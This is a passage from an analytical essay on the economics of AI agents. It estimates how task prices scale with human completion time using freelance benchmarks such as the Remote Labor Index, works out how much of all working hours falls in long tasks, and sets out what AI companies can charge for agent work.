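4. Squaring the figures for hours and adding gives 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20.
5. β is 16/20, or 0.8.

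Predicting hours from price gives 0.8 doublings of hours for each doubling of price, which implies a β of 1/0.8, or 1.25. The two methods disagree only because of the contract review, which paid $80 an hour, and the data entry, which paid $5 an hour. Without those two jobs, both methods give a β of exactly 1. With many jobs of each kind, we could compare contract reviews only with other contract reviews, which would remove most of the difference in skill.

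### An estimate from the Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) built the *Remote Labor Index*, a benchmark of 240 finished projects, such as animations advertising a pair of earbuds, furniture plans for a flat and a browser game. They hired 358 freelancers on Upwork, an online freelance marketplace, bought samples of their past work, and found some projects elsewhere. The people who had done the work reported how many hours it took and either what they had earned or what they considered a fair price for doing it again.

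The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, or about $22 an hour. The median time was 11.5 hours and the median price was $200, or about $17 an hour. The largest values were 450 hours and $22,500. A few very well-paid projects raise the average price whatever their length, so the higher rate for the averages doesn't mean that long projects pay more per hour.

About 200 projects have both a price and a time. Mazeika and colleagues report that both are roughly log-normal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. The variance of the natural logarithm is then 2 × ln(mean/median), which gives 1.84 for hours and 2.30 for price. They also report a correlation of 0.785, apparently between the logarithms. The slope is the correlation times the ratio of the standard deviations:

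β = 0.785 × √(2.30/1.84) ≈ 0.88

Predicting hours from price implies a β of 1.42 instead. The two lines give very different prices for short and long projects:

| Human completion time | Price per hour at β = 0.88 | Price per hour at β = 1.42 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | $23 | $6 |
| 10 hours | $18 | $16 |
| 100 hours | $13 | $44 |

The true β is probably closer to 0.88 than to the higher figure, which would be right only if errors in the hours caused all the scatter around the line. Some of the scatter comes from differences in freelancers' rates. With about 200 projects, sampling error gives the 0.88 estimate a range of roughly 0.78 to 0.97.

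### Errors in the recorded hours

Random errors in recorded hours make the estimate of β too low. If the errors are unrelated to the price and to the true hours, then:

estimated β = true β × λ

λ = variance of true log hours / (variance of true log hours + variance of errors)

A true β of 1 would therefore appear as 0.88 in the Remote Labor Index if errors made up 12% of the variance in log hours. The typical error would then be a factor of 1.6, as when a freelancer remembers a ten-hour job as 16 hours or as six. Errors of this size seem plausible because the freelancers were recalling past projects and many rounded their answers. Some gave a range, and Mazeika and colleagues took the midpoint. The estimate of 0.88 is thus weak evidence that β is below 1.

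Other errors push the estimate towards 1, whatever the true value is. A freelancer who has forgotten how many hours a task took might divide its price by a usual hourly rate, and one who has to estimate a fair price might multiply the hours by that rate.

The freelancers' records also cast some doubt on the level of the prices. On average, they had earned $23,364 on Upwork for 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour, less than half the rate that the projects imply. They may have sold samples of their best-paid work, or reported too few hours. Either distortion affects β only if it changes with project length.

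Automatically recorded times can also be inaccurate. In *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Hara, Adams and colleagues (2017) studied a site where people do tiny online tasks such as labelling images. Their browser plugin logged the pay, acceptance time and submission time for 3.8 million tasks by 2,676 workers. Workers often accept several tasks at once, so that nobody else takes them, and then do them one by one. If a worker accepted five identical one-minute tasks together, the recorded times would be one, two, three, four and five minutes for the same pay, which gives a β of zero.

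To reduce double counting of time, Hara and colleagues grouped overlapping tasks into one working session, which raised their estimate of median pay from $2.54 to $3.18 an hour. When they also grouped tasks less than a minute apart, and so counted the gaps as work, the estimate fell to $1.77.

Comparing jobs only within the same occupation removes pay for skill but worsens the bias from errors in hours, because it removes real differences in job length between occupations and none of the errors. If the errors are large enough to turn a true β of 1 into 0.88 in the Remote Labor Index, and half of the true variance in log hours lies between occupations, the estimate within occupations would be about 0.78.

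### Timed tasks with a separate price

In *OmegaUse-OfficeVal*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) timed people at work instead of relying on anyone's memory. Their team at Baidu, a Chinese technology company, collected 100 office tasks, such as formatting an academic paper or calculating a payroll, and paid 20 people to do them without AI. At least two people did each task, and a third did it if one of the first two took more than 1.3 times as long as the other. The recorded time for each task is the average of the two shortest times, including any time spent fixing work that failed a quality check. Recorded times average 2.32 hours, with a median of 2.03 and a maximum of 8.35.

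The prices are less reliable. For about a fifth of the tasks, office workers based the price on similar jobs they had outsourced online. For the rest, three experts each estimated a price from the occupation, the task's complexity and typical pay, and Zhou and colleagues averaged the estimates after dropping clear outliers. The mean price is $6.86 and the median $5.11, or about $2.50 to $3 an hour.

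If an expert prices a task by multiplying the estimated hours by their usual rate, β will be close to 1 by assumption. The outsourced fifth of the tasks is therefore the most useful part, but it contains only twenty tasks. With as much scatter as in the Remote Labor Index, the margin of error on β would be about ±0.35.

Zhou and colleagues have released the hours and prices for all 100 tasks, so anyone can run the regression. If prices and hours are log-normal here too, the published averages imply that β is about 1.5 times the correlation between log price and log hours. A correlation of 0.5 would give a β of 0.74, and one of 0.8 would give 1.19.

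Errors in the measured hours bias β more for these tasks than for those in the Remote Labor Index, because the lengths of these tasks vary less. The variance of log hours is about 0.27 here and 1.84 in the Index, so a typical error of 20% in the hours would bias β as much here as an error of 60% would there.

Timing two people on the same task also lets researchers correct the bias. The correlation between the two sets of log times estimates λ for a single timing. If that correlation were 0.8, λ for the average of the two log times would be about 0.89, and dividing the estimated β by 0.89 would undo the bias. This method counts differences in speed between the two people as errors.

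Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, recorded the screens and keystrokes of 48 people they hired on Upwork. Three people did each task and charged $24.79 on average. Recording people as they work is probably the best way to measure hours, but the study covered only 16 tasks.

### Prices without hours

SWE-Lancer (Miserendino et al., 2025) has the most convincing prices. *Can AI Freelancers Compete?* (Noever and McKee, 2025) describes it as more than 1,400 software tasks from Upwork with $1 million in real payouts. The payouts range from $50 for a simple bug fix to $32,000 for a complex feature and average about $700.

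A payout is a market price, which is what a seller of AI agents needs to know. But without completion times, the 640-fold range in payouts could reflect very different ranges of task length. If the $50 fix takes one hour, the $32,000 feature would take 640 hours at β = 1, about 220 hours at β = 1.2 and about 1,300 hours at β = 0.9.

*UpBench* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 322 Upwork jobs drawn from records of verified payments. The records include each contract's start and end dates, but these measure calendar duration rather than hours worked. Using calendar duration in place of hours worked would add large errors and push the estimate of β towards zero.

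Noever and McKee also made their own benchmark of 1,115 tasks from job posts on another marketplace, Freelancer.com. Prices range from about $50 to more than $5,000, with a median of about $250. They trained a statistical model to predict each price from the job's skill tags, such as "Excel" or "machine learning". The model predicts about the same price for two jobs with the same tags even if one takes ten times as long, so using its predictions would make the estimate of β too low.

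The benchmark also simplified the jobs but kept their prices. A post asking for a machine-learning algorithm inside a phone app might become a task to write just the algorithm. Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, was credited with $1.52 million of the available $1.6 million. No client paid these prices for the simplified tasks, so the total is weak evidence of what an AI freelancer could earn.

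### Values computed from hours and wages

GDPval, a benchmark from OpenAI, covers professional tasks in 44 occupations. Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues (2026), in *Joules-to-GDP*, used 220 of its tasks to estimate how much economic value AI systems produce per unit of energy. They followed GDPval's method of valuing a task:

value = expert's hours × median hourly wage in the occupation

Suppose a task's value is calculated as the hours it takes times the worker's hourly wage. If accountants earn $40 an hour, a two-hour accounting task is worth $80 and a ten-hour one $400. β is then exactly 1 within every occupation, whatever buyers would pay, and a regression within an occupation would fit perfectly, unlike a regression on real prices.

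Across occupations, β can still differ from 1, but only because wages differ, as with the bookkeeper and the auditor:

β = 1 + (slope of log wage on log hours)

The slope depends on which tasks the benchmark's designers chose for each occupation, so it isn't evidence that clients pay more per hour for longer tasks.

Zeinali and colleagues also valued the tasks using the hours of experts working with AI, which were about 23% lower on average. Under the formula, a task is worth 23% less if the expert finishes it in 23% less time. This makes sense for replacement cost, but the buyer's benefit is unchanged if the client receives the same report.

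*AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects 94 tasks from seven companies that use AI agents in their main business, and converts agents' scores into the dollar value of the professional labour delivered. Values based on labour costs all have the same problem, though they can still help an employer decide whether an agent is cheaper than a person.

### Fixed prices and hourly contracts

When a client pays a freelancer by the hour, pay rises in proportion to time (β = 1), so a discount or premium for longer jobs can appear only in fixed-price contracts. On the freelance platform studied in *Making Talk Cheap* (2025), clients posted 2.7 times as many fixed-price jobs as hourly ones between 2021 and 2024. The fixed-price jobs typically took a few hours or days.

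Clients tend to choose hourly pay for complex projects that they can't specify in advance, so a set of fixed-price jobs lacks many of the long, open-ended tasks that forecasters care about most. Adding hourly contracts creates another problem, because the two kinds of contract attract different people.

In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) ran an experiment in which data-entry workers chose between a fixed hourly wage and pay per item. The experiment found evidence of moral hazard (people put in less effort when their pay is guaranteed) and adverse selection (less productive people are more likely to choose the guarantee). Workers paid by results should therefore earn more per hour. If a five-hour fixed-price job pays $30 an hour and a 50-hour hourly contract pays $25 an hour, β is 0.92, even if neither type of contract pays less per hour for longer jobs.

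Budgets in job posts are even harder to interpret. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, a joint report by OpenAI and Upwork, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared posts that ask for AI skills or tools with other posts in the same category and month. The AI-related posts had fixed-price budgets about 52% higher. They also asked for slightly more tasks on average, and those on hourly contracts offered higher rates. If the rates were 10% higher, a 52% larger budget would mean projects about 38% longer, and β would be 1.3. It would exceed 1 because of the premium for AI skills, not because longer projects pay more per hour.

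### Jobs missing from the data

Benchmark designers want tasks that they can describe completely and grade fairly, so they leave out many kinds of work:

| Data set | Omitted work |
|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Teamwork, work that needs contact with the client, open-ended roles, most legal work, and kinds of writing that AI already does well |
| OmegaUse-OfficeVal | Short or simple tasks, and anything too hard for a junior office worker |
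| SWE-Lancer | Everything except software work |
| UpBench | Hourly contracts, jobs with several payment stages, and complex or vague projects |

These data sets omit team projects and close work with a client, where handovers and single mistakes cost the most. Such work probably includes the tasks with the highest β, so β for all paid work could be higher than for these data sets.

Limits on price also distort the estimate. Suppose long and short jobs pay the same hourly rate on average, but rates vary a lot from job to job. A data set that omits jobs above $1,000 includes a 100-hour job only if it paid $10 an hour or less. One that omits jobs below $50 includes a one-hour job only if it paid at least $50. Either limit makes short jobs look better paid per hour than long ones, so the estimate of β is too low.

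Freelance marketplaces also connect clients with workers in countries where pay is low. On the platform in *Making Talk Cheap*, more freelancers live in India than in any other country. Finding someone who charges $10 an hour less saves $1,000 on a 100-hour job but only $10 on a one-hour job, so clients have more reason to look for cheaper workers for long jobs. Such searching would lower β for market prices, though none of these researchers tested this.

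Pooling data sets can produce an even larger error. The median time and price were 2 hours and $5 for OmegaUse-OfficeVal tasks, and 11.5 hours and $200 for Remote Labor Index tasks. A line through these two points gives a β of about 2.1. This β exceeds 1 almost entirely because the line compares junior office work in China with design and engineering work on an international marketplace.

### The tasks that agents now complete

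AI agents don't always do worse on benchmarks with longer tasks. Epoch AI's *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* compares three benchmarks whose tasks take people 29, 2 and 7 hours on average. The best scores in February 2026 were 4% on the 29-hour tasks, 30% on the two-hour tasks and 74% on the seven-hour tasks. The benchmarks use different grading methods, which could explain some of the gap. Within OmegaUse-OfficeVal, which grades all its tasks the same way, both people and AI models scored lower on longer tasks.

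Scores on the Remote Labor Index, the benchmark with 29-hour tasks, have risen quickly. In the original test, human judges rated the best agent's work at least as good as the freelancer's on 2.5% of projects. Anthropic (2026), in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November, so agents can now do many projects that take a freelancer several hours and sell for $100 or more.

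The share of projects an agent completes can differ widely from its share of their total price, because a few projects account for most of that price. The best agent in the original test completed 2.5% of the projects but only 1.2% of the total price ($1,720 of $143,991). If the 41% of projects that Fable 5.2 completed were also priced at about half the average, they would make up around 20% of the total. If they were the cheapest 41%, they would make up only about 4%.

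## How much of all work lies in long tasks

If every human-hour is worth about the same, an agent with a longer time horizon earns more only because more hours of work come within its reach. How many more depends on how people divide their working hours between short and long tasks:

share of work within reach = hours people spend on tasks no longer than the horizon / hours they spend on all tasks

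To estimate how much of all work lies in long tasks, a forecaster needs a list of the tasks people do, how long each takes a human, and how often each comes up. Counting tasks alone would leave out the hours and frequencies.

### Counting tasks

A team at a hackathon on the economics of AI had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, estimate how long a human needs to complete each O*NET task that can be done remotely. About 80% of the estimates were eight hours or less, and few were more than a week. The team then calculated that automating 80% of the tasks in the five occupation groups best suited to remote work would affect $3.72 trillion of work.

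The task lengths are uncertain. The team calibrated the model by estimating the lengths of a hundred tasks, using data where possible, and changing the prompt and the model until its answers came close enough to theirs. The 80% therefore depends heavily on the team's estimates. The model gave ranges, and its range for doing and publishing research ran from 40 hours to a year. The team calls this a 216-fold difference, which is right only if a year has about 8,640 hours, so they seem to have counted nights and weekends. With 2,000 working hours in a year, the difference is 50-fold. They also applied the 80% to all five groups, although architecture and engineering fell short of it.

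A bigger problem is converting a share of tasks into a share of wages. Having 80% of tasks within reach puts 80% of wages within reach only if those short tasks take up 80% of people's time.

### Counting hours

Suppose task lengths are log-normal, with a median of 4 hours and a standard deviation of 1.5 in the natural logarithm. About two-thirds of tasks then take between 54 minutes and 18 hours. For a horizon h, a median m and a standard deviation s, the shares are:

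share of tasks = Φ(ln(h/m)/s)

share of hours = Φ(ln(h/m)/s − s)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard bell curve gives a value below x. With h = 8, the first formula gives Φ(0.46), or 68%, and the second gives Φ(−1.04), or 15%. Two-thirds of the tasks take a working day or less, but they contain less than a sixth of the work. Half of all the hours are in tasks longer than 38 hours.

Here is what each doubling of the horizon adds (rounded):

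| Horizon | Share of tasks | Added by the last doubling | Share of hours | Added by the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 hours | 50% | | 7% | |
| 8 hours | 68% | 18 points | 15% | 8 points |
| 16 hours | 82% | 14 points | 28% | 13 points |
| 32 hours | 92% | 9 points | 45% | 17 points |
| 64 hours | 97% | 5 points | 64% | 18 points |
| 128 hours | 99% | 2 points | 79% | 15 points |
| 256 hours | 99.7% | 1 point | 90% | 11 points |

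In this example, the doubling from 32 to 64 hours is the most valuable when measured by hours of work, though progress beyond 16 hours hardly matters when measured by number of tasks. Public models now reach 27 hours, which covers 90% of tasks and 41% of hours. Two more doublings would raise the share of hours to 76%.

If β isn't 1, replacing the last s in the second formula with β × s gives the share of total value. Tasks of up to eight hours then hold 19% of the value at β = 0.9 and 12% at β = 1.1. The spread of task lengths matters much more than this change in β. With the same median, tasks of up to eight hours hold 38% of the hours if the standard deviation is 1 and 5% if it is 2. Their share of all tasks changes less, from 76% to 64%, so a forecaster can estimate that share fairly well and still be far off on the share of hours.

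The same correction applies to the $3.72 trillion. If 80% of tasks take eight hours or less and the standard deviation is 1.5, those tasks account for about 26% of the hours, which would be worth about $1.2 trillion.

### What workers say about task length

The best evidence on how long tasks really take comes from people who do them. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, surveyed American workers on 12,078 examples of 6,648 O*NET tasks. Each worker had at least six months' experience in the relevant occupation. They estimated how long an example would take and rated answers from five AI models without knowing that AI had written them.

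The median time was 2.75 hours and the mean was 10.6. A tenth of the examples took half an hour or less, and a tenth took 25 hours or more. Counting tasks is therefore a misleading way to judge how much work lies in long ones. Whatever the shape of the distribution, the shorter half of the examples account for at most 13% of the total hours, since each took at most 2.75 hours, and the longest tenth account for at least 23%.

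A log-normal distribution with this median and mean has a standard deviation of about 1.64 in log time, close to the 1.5 in the example above. Under this distribution, tasks of eight hours or less make up 74% of tasks but only 16% of hours. The standard deviation of the times themselves would be about 40 hours, but the actual figure is 26, so the very longest tasks probably account for somewhat less of the work than the distribution implies.

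Task lengths also differ between occupations. The average example took about 20 hours in computing and mathematics, 17 in management, 3 in office support and 1.3 in healthcare support. Long tasks are therefore more common in some better-paid occupations, so short tasks probably account for an even smaller share of wages than of hours.

### When longer tasks are barely harder

An agent succeeds only half the time on tasks as long as its horizon, but the table counts every task up to that length as one it can do and every longer task as one it can't. METR's horizons are four to six times shorter at 80% success, so a 27-hour horizon falls to about five hours. In the log-normal example, tasks up to that length make up 56% of tasks and 9% of hours.

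Mertens and colleagues found a much gentler decline in success as tasks get longer. Averaged over the 41 models they tested, released between June 2023 and August 2025, their fitted curve gives a 63% chance of an acceptable answer on a one-hour task, 57% on a ten-hour task and 50% on a 100-hour task. An answer is "acceptable" if a manager would take it without edits as at least minimally sufficient. Doubling a task's length lowers the chance by only about two percentage points.

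This makes doubling times hard to interpret. In the March version of their paper, Mertens and colleagues estimated that the length of task models could do at a given success rate doubled every 3.8 months, close to METR's latest estimate of 3.6. In the July version, which had more than three times as many ratings, the estimate fell to 2.7 months. The yearly gain in success rates hardly changed, at 8 to 11 percentage points in March and 8 to 10 in July. On a curve this flat, any two-point improvement in success rates counts as a doubling of task length, so small changes in the estimates change the doubling time a lot. Mertens and colleagues therefore prefer to measure progress by success rates.

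If the flat curve is right, it also matters less whether one counts tasks or hours. The models succeeded on 60% of the examples, and the same curve implies they would succeed on tasks that account for about 53% of the hours. Better models would then raise success on short and long tasks at the same time, and the surge of new work that the table shows between 16 and 128 hours wouldn't happen.

The flat curve probably doesn't carry over to the long tasks that agents do. Each prompt had to be short and contain all the necessary information, and the models had to answer in 700 words or fewer. Week-long tasks that fit this format are unusual, because much of the difficulty in a long project is finding information and keeping track of it. Errors in the reported times could also flatten the curve, but Mertens and colleagues calculate that workers would typically have to be wrong by a factor of 5.5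 to explain the whole gap between this curve and METR's steeper one.

### Lengths from real usage

*Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (Anthropic, 2025) uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to estimate how long a competent professional without AI would have needed for the tasks in 100,000 Claude conversations. The average was 1.4 hours, or about $55 of labour at the wages of the matching occupations.

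They checked the method on 1,000 software tasks with recorded times. On a logarithmic scale, Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.46 with the real times, compared with 0.67 for the developers' own estimates. Claude saw only a title and a description, while the developers knew the code. Claude's estimates were too high for short tasks and too low for long ones, so real lengths vary more than the estimates do. In the log-normal example, more variation means that long tasks make up a larger share of all hours.

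Anthropic's January 2026 Economic Index report gives a longer average, 3.1 hours for chat conversations. Some of the increase probably comes from how the averages were calculated. The earlier team took the median length for each kind of task before averaging, which limits the effect of long outliers, while the later figure looks like a plain average over conversations.

All these figures describe the work people bring to Claude, so they are a poor guide to how long tasks are in general. This selection also affects success rates. Extrapolating from the January chat data gives a 50% success rate on tasks of about 19 hours, while in METR's tests the same model reached 50% on tasks of about two hours. Anthropic (2026) explains that users break complex work into steps, correct Claude along the way, and bring tasks they are more confident will work.

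### How often each task comes up

The log-normal example assumes that long tasks come up as often as short ones. Consider a bookkeeper who spends an hour every working day entering invoices and 40 hours once a year preparing the annual accounts. What share of these hours goes to short tasks?

- Half, if each task on the list counts once.
- 2%, if each task counts by its length (1 hour out of 41).
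- 87%, if each task counts by its hours over the year (260 out of 300).

Only the last answer describes the bookkeeper's time. Some pattern like this is unavoidable, because a person can do a one-hour task every day but a 100-hour task at most 20 times a year.

In the log-normal example, if a task four times as long comes up half as often, tasks of up to eight hours account for 39% of the hours rather than 15%. If it comes up a quarter as often, every task on the list takes up the same total time each year, so the share of hours equals the share of tasks, 68%. The hackathon team's 80% could therefore be nearly right for hours too, but the team had no frequency data to show it. The work within reach in their five occupation groups could be worth anywhere from $1.2 trillion to $3.7 trillion, depending on how fast frequency falls with length.

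Anthropic has done a similar calculation for whole occupations. It multiplied Claude's success rate on each task by the task's share of the working day, which it based on estimated hours and on O*NET's survey of how often people do the task. People used Claude for only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but the occupation ranked among the highest because one of the two, reading and entering data, fills most of their day. Claude covered half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory research that takes the most time.

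### Where one task ends and the next begins

Task lengths also depend on how a task is defined. An O*NET entry for "debugging" could mean fixing one small error or reworking a whole program. In Anthropic's data on businesses that connect their own software to Claude, the average task took 1.7 hours, but the researchers could see only individual requests and their answers, with nothing linking one request to the next. A 40-hour job split into 40 equal requests would appear in the data as 40 one-hour tasks.

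How work divides into tasks can also depend on the tool. Anthropic (2026) compared people writing blog posts in ordinary chat and in Claude Code, its agent for programmers. The typical chat took 13 exchanges, while the typical Claude Code session had a single instruction from the user. The posts were similar, but you could count the chat as 13 small tasks and the session as one larger task.

Task length matters only because the boundaries between tasks aren't arbitrary. Ho (2025) points out in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* that if they were, an AI able to do every one-second task could automate the whole economy, since every job consists of seconds. Ho calls this absurd because the pieces of a job depend on each other, and it becomes hard to tell which piece caused a failure. For the same reason, people lose time when they split up a job.

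METR's definition of a task, a unit of work that nobody can trivially split, is the sensible one for forecasting. O*NET's tasks often don't meet this definition. "Teaching economics", for example, covers a semester of work, including grading that a colleague could take over and a syllabus whose parts need to fit together. How much work counts as long depends on how many of these pieces need the same person.

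### The ten-minute puzzle

In the spring of 2025, METR's measurements suggested that the best AI systems could do tasks that take people about an hour. Ho begins the essay by asking why billions of people were still writing emails, when most emails take less than an hour to write.

A time horizon applies to one kind of work, and METR measured its horizon mostly on software tasks. Ho notes that a similar analysis of chess would have given computers horizons of hours or days as early as the early 1990s. On OSWorld, a set of simple computer tasks that take people about two minutes, the best AI systems scored a little over 40% when Ho wrote, while people scored about 73%. Ho expected AI to pass 85% by the end of that year, so the gap was likely to be temporary, but a one-hour horizon in software didn't mean a one-hour horizon in every kind of work.

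The horizon also depends on how reliable the agent must be. Ho extended METR's curve to 99% success, where the horizon is about 100 times shorter than at 50%. At that ratio, today's 27-hour horizon would shrink to 16 minutes, and in the log-normal example, tasks that short account for less than 0.1% of all hours. METR's staff warn that they have too little data to estimate horizons at such high success rates. METR's human testers also completed only about half of the one-hour tasks, though Ho argues that many of them gave up out of boredom or lacked the expertise. A buyer who can check the result cheaply and have the agent try again doesn't need 99% reliability. The 16-minute horizon therefore matters most for work where a mistake is expensive or hard to spot.

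Ho's last reason is that AI lacks context. Ho went through some emails from the previous year, such as a follow-up to a conversation about a project and a request for feedback on someone's work. An AI could easily have written fluent replies, but it didn't know what people had said in the earlier conversation or which opportunities Ho wanted to pursue. Giving an AI access to a calendar is easy, but recording everyday conversations would raise privacy and security problems, and people would have to accept it. A person may write such a reply in five minutes, but uses months of experience to do it.

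This weakness affects the whole calculation of work within reach. Mertens and colleagues gave the models all the information needed for each task, but warn that supplying it in a real company can be difficult, costly or restricted by regulation. Their sample also started with only the 63% of O*NET tasks for which a language model might save at least a tenth of the time.

The need for physical presence puts more work out of AI's reach. An AI can draft a home inspector's report, but the inspector still has to visit the house. Work that depends on other people is harder to place on a scale of hours. A manager may need only ten minutes to settle a dispute between two employees, but the employees have to accept the manager's judgment. In Anthropic's spring 2026 survey of Claude users, many respondents named judgment and management as abilities that AI lacks.

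Even where agents can do the work, someone has to decide what they should do and look at the results. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found that by August the company's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Reading everything their agents produced would have taken even non-technical employees half the working week. If the agents' output doubled again, reading it all would take the whole week, so employees have started building tools to monitor agents instead.

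Most companies are at an earlier stage. For Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), researchers interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. Interviewees said the most valuable uses often required reorganizing roles and workplaces around AI. That reorganization takes time, however quickly the time horizon doubles.

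## What an AI company can charge for a long task

An agent that can do a 40-hour task won't necessarily earn its seller 40 hours' pay. A person paid $120 an hour would cost $4,800, but the agent's seller will get less because agents fail, someone has to check their work, and other companies sell agents too.

### The most a buyer should pay

Suppose the agent succeeds half the time and checking each result takes a person four hours, or $480. When the agent fails, the buyer hires a person for $4,800 after all. Trying the agent first therefore costs its fee, plus $480 for the check, plus $2,400 on average for the person. That is cheaper than hiring the person straight away only if the fee is below $1,920. In general:

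ceiling per attempt = p × V − c

where p is the chance of success, V is what the finished task is worth to the buyer and c is the cost of checking. V is the replacement cost if the buyer would otherwise hire someone. If the finished task is worth only $3,000 to the buyer, nobody would pay a person $4,800 for it, and the ceiling is $1,020.

For the $4,800 task, the ceiling depends on reliability and checking like this:

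| Chance of success | Checking takes 4 hours | Checking takes 8 hours | Checking takes 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | $720 | $240 | Nothing |
| 50% | $1,920 | $1,440 | $480 |
| 80% | $3,360 | $2,880 | $1,920 |
| 95% | $4,080 | $3,600 | $2,640 |

In the formula, each extra percentage point of success is worth $48. METR notes in a review of ways to score agents that, in some uses, going from 95% to 100% success is worth far more than going from 40% to 45%. One reason is that a buyer who trusts the agent enough can skip the check, which raises the ceiling by another $480. Mistakes that get past the check lower the ceiling. If an agent is five percentage points more likely than a person to leave an error that costs $20,000, the ceiling drops by $1,000.

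For any one agent, the price ceiling rises more slowly than the length of the task. An agent that succeeds on 50% of 27-hour tasks succeeds on 80% of tasks that take about five hours. If checking takes a tenth of the human completion time, the ceiling is $84 per human-hour on the five-hour task and $48 on the 27-hour one. That gives a β of about 0.67, even though the replacement cost has a β of exactly 1. The hourly ceiling doesn't fall with task length if we compare successive agents at the same success rate and checking still takes a tenth of the time. An agent that succeeded on half of 270-hour tasks would then have a ceiling of $48 an hour on those.

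### The least a seller can accept

A seller loses money on any attempt that brings in less than its computing cost. If the cost ratio is 3%, that cost is $144 for the 40-hour task. Any price between $144 and $1,920 leaves both sides better off, so the captured share per attempt could be anywhere from 3% to 40%.

Competition determines where in that range the price settles. A company with the only capable agent could charge close to $1,920. Two companies with equally good agents would undercut each other until the price was close to $144. If one agent is better, its seller can charge more than the rival, but only by as much as the better agent saves the buyer. For example, if the rival costs $200 per attempt and succeeds 40% of the time, an agent that succeeds 50% of the time saves the buyer another $480 on average (a tenth of $4,800), so its seller can charge up to $680. The same ten-point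 lead is worth only $12 on a one-hour task, which is a reason to expect the best models to earn their largest premiums on long tasks.

### Is computing getting more expensive?

If the cost ratio were above 40%, no sale would be possible, because the lowest price the company could accept would be higher than the most the customer would pay. The philosopher Toby Ord argued in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) that some models were already in that range.

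Ord used a METR chart showing how far several models' time horizons grew as METR let them spend more on each task. Ord divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost, then compared it with about $120 an hour for a human software engineer. At their cheapest, the models ranged from $0.40 an hour for Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 3.5 to $40 for OpenAI's o3. Hourly costs were much higher near the limit of each model's ability. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. o3 cost $350 an hour at its full horizon of 1.5 hours.

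The models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord took this as moderate evidence that hourly costs were rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflected unsustainable spending. He cautioned that the chart covered few models, and that METR had estimated the cost of OpenAI's models from the prices of o1, an older and expensive model.

A rival calculation from 2026 uses METR's records of individual runs. For each model, it looks at completed tasks close in length to the model's 50% time horizon and divides the cost of the tokens (the chunks of text that models read and write) by the cost of a person doing the same task. The median ratio for recent frontier models is near 3%, with no upward trend from one model to the next. Among completed tasks, longer ones didn't have higher ratios either.

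The two results differ so much because Ord's figure is the spending limit a model needs to reach a given horizon, while the rival figure is the cost of a typical success. The limit has to cover the most expensive successes, including some on tasks much longer than the horizon. In effect, Ord divided the price of a four-hour task by a horizon of 1.6 hours. GPT-5, for example, completed one- to two-hour tasks at a median cost of $1.29, while Ord's method requires a budget of more than $10 for a horizon in that range. Across models, Ord's method gives hourly costs 9 to 64 times the median.

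The 3% is the better guide to what a buyer would spend, but it is somewhat too low because it leaves out failures. If half the attempts fail and a failure costs as much as a success, the ratio is 6% for each finished task. Models may also succeed mainly on tasks that happen to be cheap. But the trend seems sound, because the horizon would still have doubled about every three months if METR had counted only successes that cost less than 1/32 of a person's pay. So the rising spending that worried Ord doesn't seem to be driving the growth in time horizons.

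Both calculations use the token prices that customers pay, which include the AI company's profit. The $144 is therefore closer to today's price for an attempt than to the company's cost. If half of it were profit, the true floor would be $72. Buyers of long tasks already pay much closer to the floor than to the ceiling.

### Why buyers stop spending early

Buyers could respond to such low prices by spending more on each task, for example by letting the agent work for longer or by running several attempts. Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, explains why they may not. Cunningham, an economist at METR, starts from a buyer who gets value V = f(E) from spending E on agents:

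1. The buyer chooses E to make f(E) − E as large as possible.
2. At the best choice, one more dollar of spending adds exactly one dollar of value, so f′(E) = 1.
3. The elasticity of returns to spending, which is the percentage gain in value from spending 1% more, is ε = f′(E) × E/V.
4. Since f′(E) = 1, ε = E/V.

Spending divided by value therefore equals the elasticity. If 1% more spending adds only 0.1% more value, the buyer will spend a tenth of what the work is worth. For example, if the value is 1,000 × E^0.1 dollars, where E is spending in dollars, the buyer does best to spend $167 and get work worth $1,668. Doubling the budget would add only $120 of value for another $167.

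Cutting prices doesn't help the seller much in this situation. If the price of tokens halved, the buyer in the example would use more than twice as many but spend only 8% more. With an elasticity of 0.5, spending would double.

Cunningham thinks the elasticity is lower for agents than for people, because an agent can usually either do a task cheaply or not do it at all. There are few tasks that an agent can do but only at a higher cost than a person. This fits the 3% figure better than it fits Ord's expensive region. It also means that a company's spending on agents is a poor measure of the value it gets from them.

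*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) describes how returns could run out so quickly. In the model, people and robots pick apples from a tree. The robots are cheap but can reach only the low branches, so running them again achieves little once they have picked most of the apples there.

Suppose an agent can find at most half the possible improvements to a program. Each $1,000 spent on the agent finds 63% of the remaining improvements it is able to find, while each $10,000 of human labour finds 63% of all the remaining improvements. By Cunningham and Shetty's formula, the buyer should spend about $2,200 on the agent and the rest on people, whether the total budget is $10,000 or $1 million. The agent's share of the progress would have taken $5,900 of human labour. If a better agent could find 80% of the improvements, the buyer would spend about $3,600 on it, and its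 share would have taken people $15,000. The agent's work would be worth 2.6 times as much, but its seller's revenue would be only 1.6 times as high.

The model fits a project with a limited stock of improvements, such as making one program faster. It fits recurring work less well. A company gets new invoices every month, so an agent that processes them never runs out of easy work.

### The expenditure horizon

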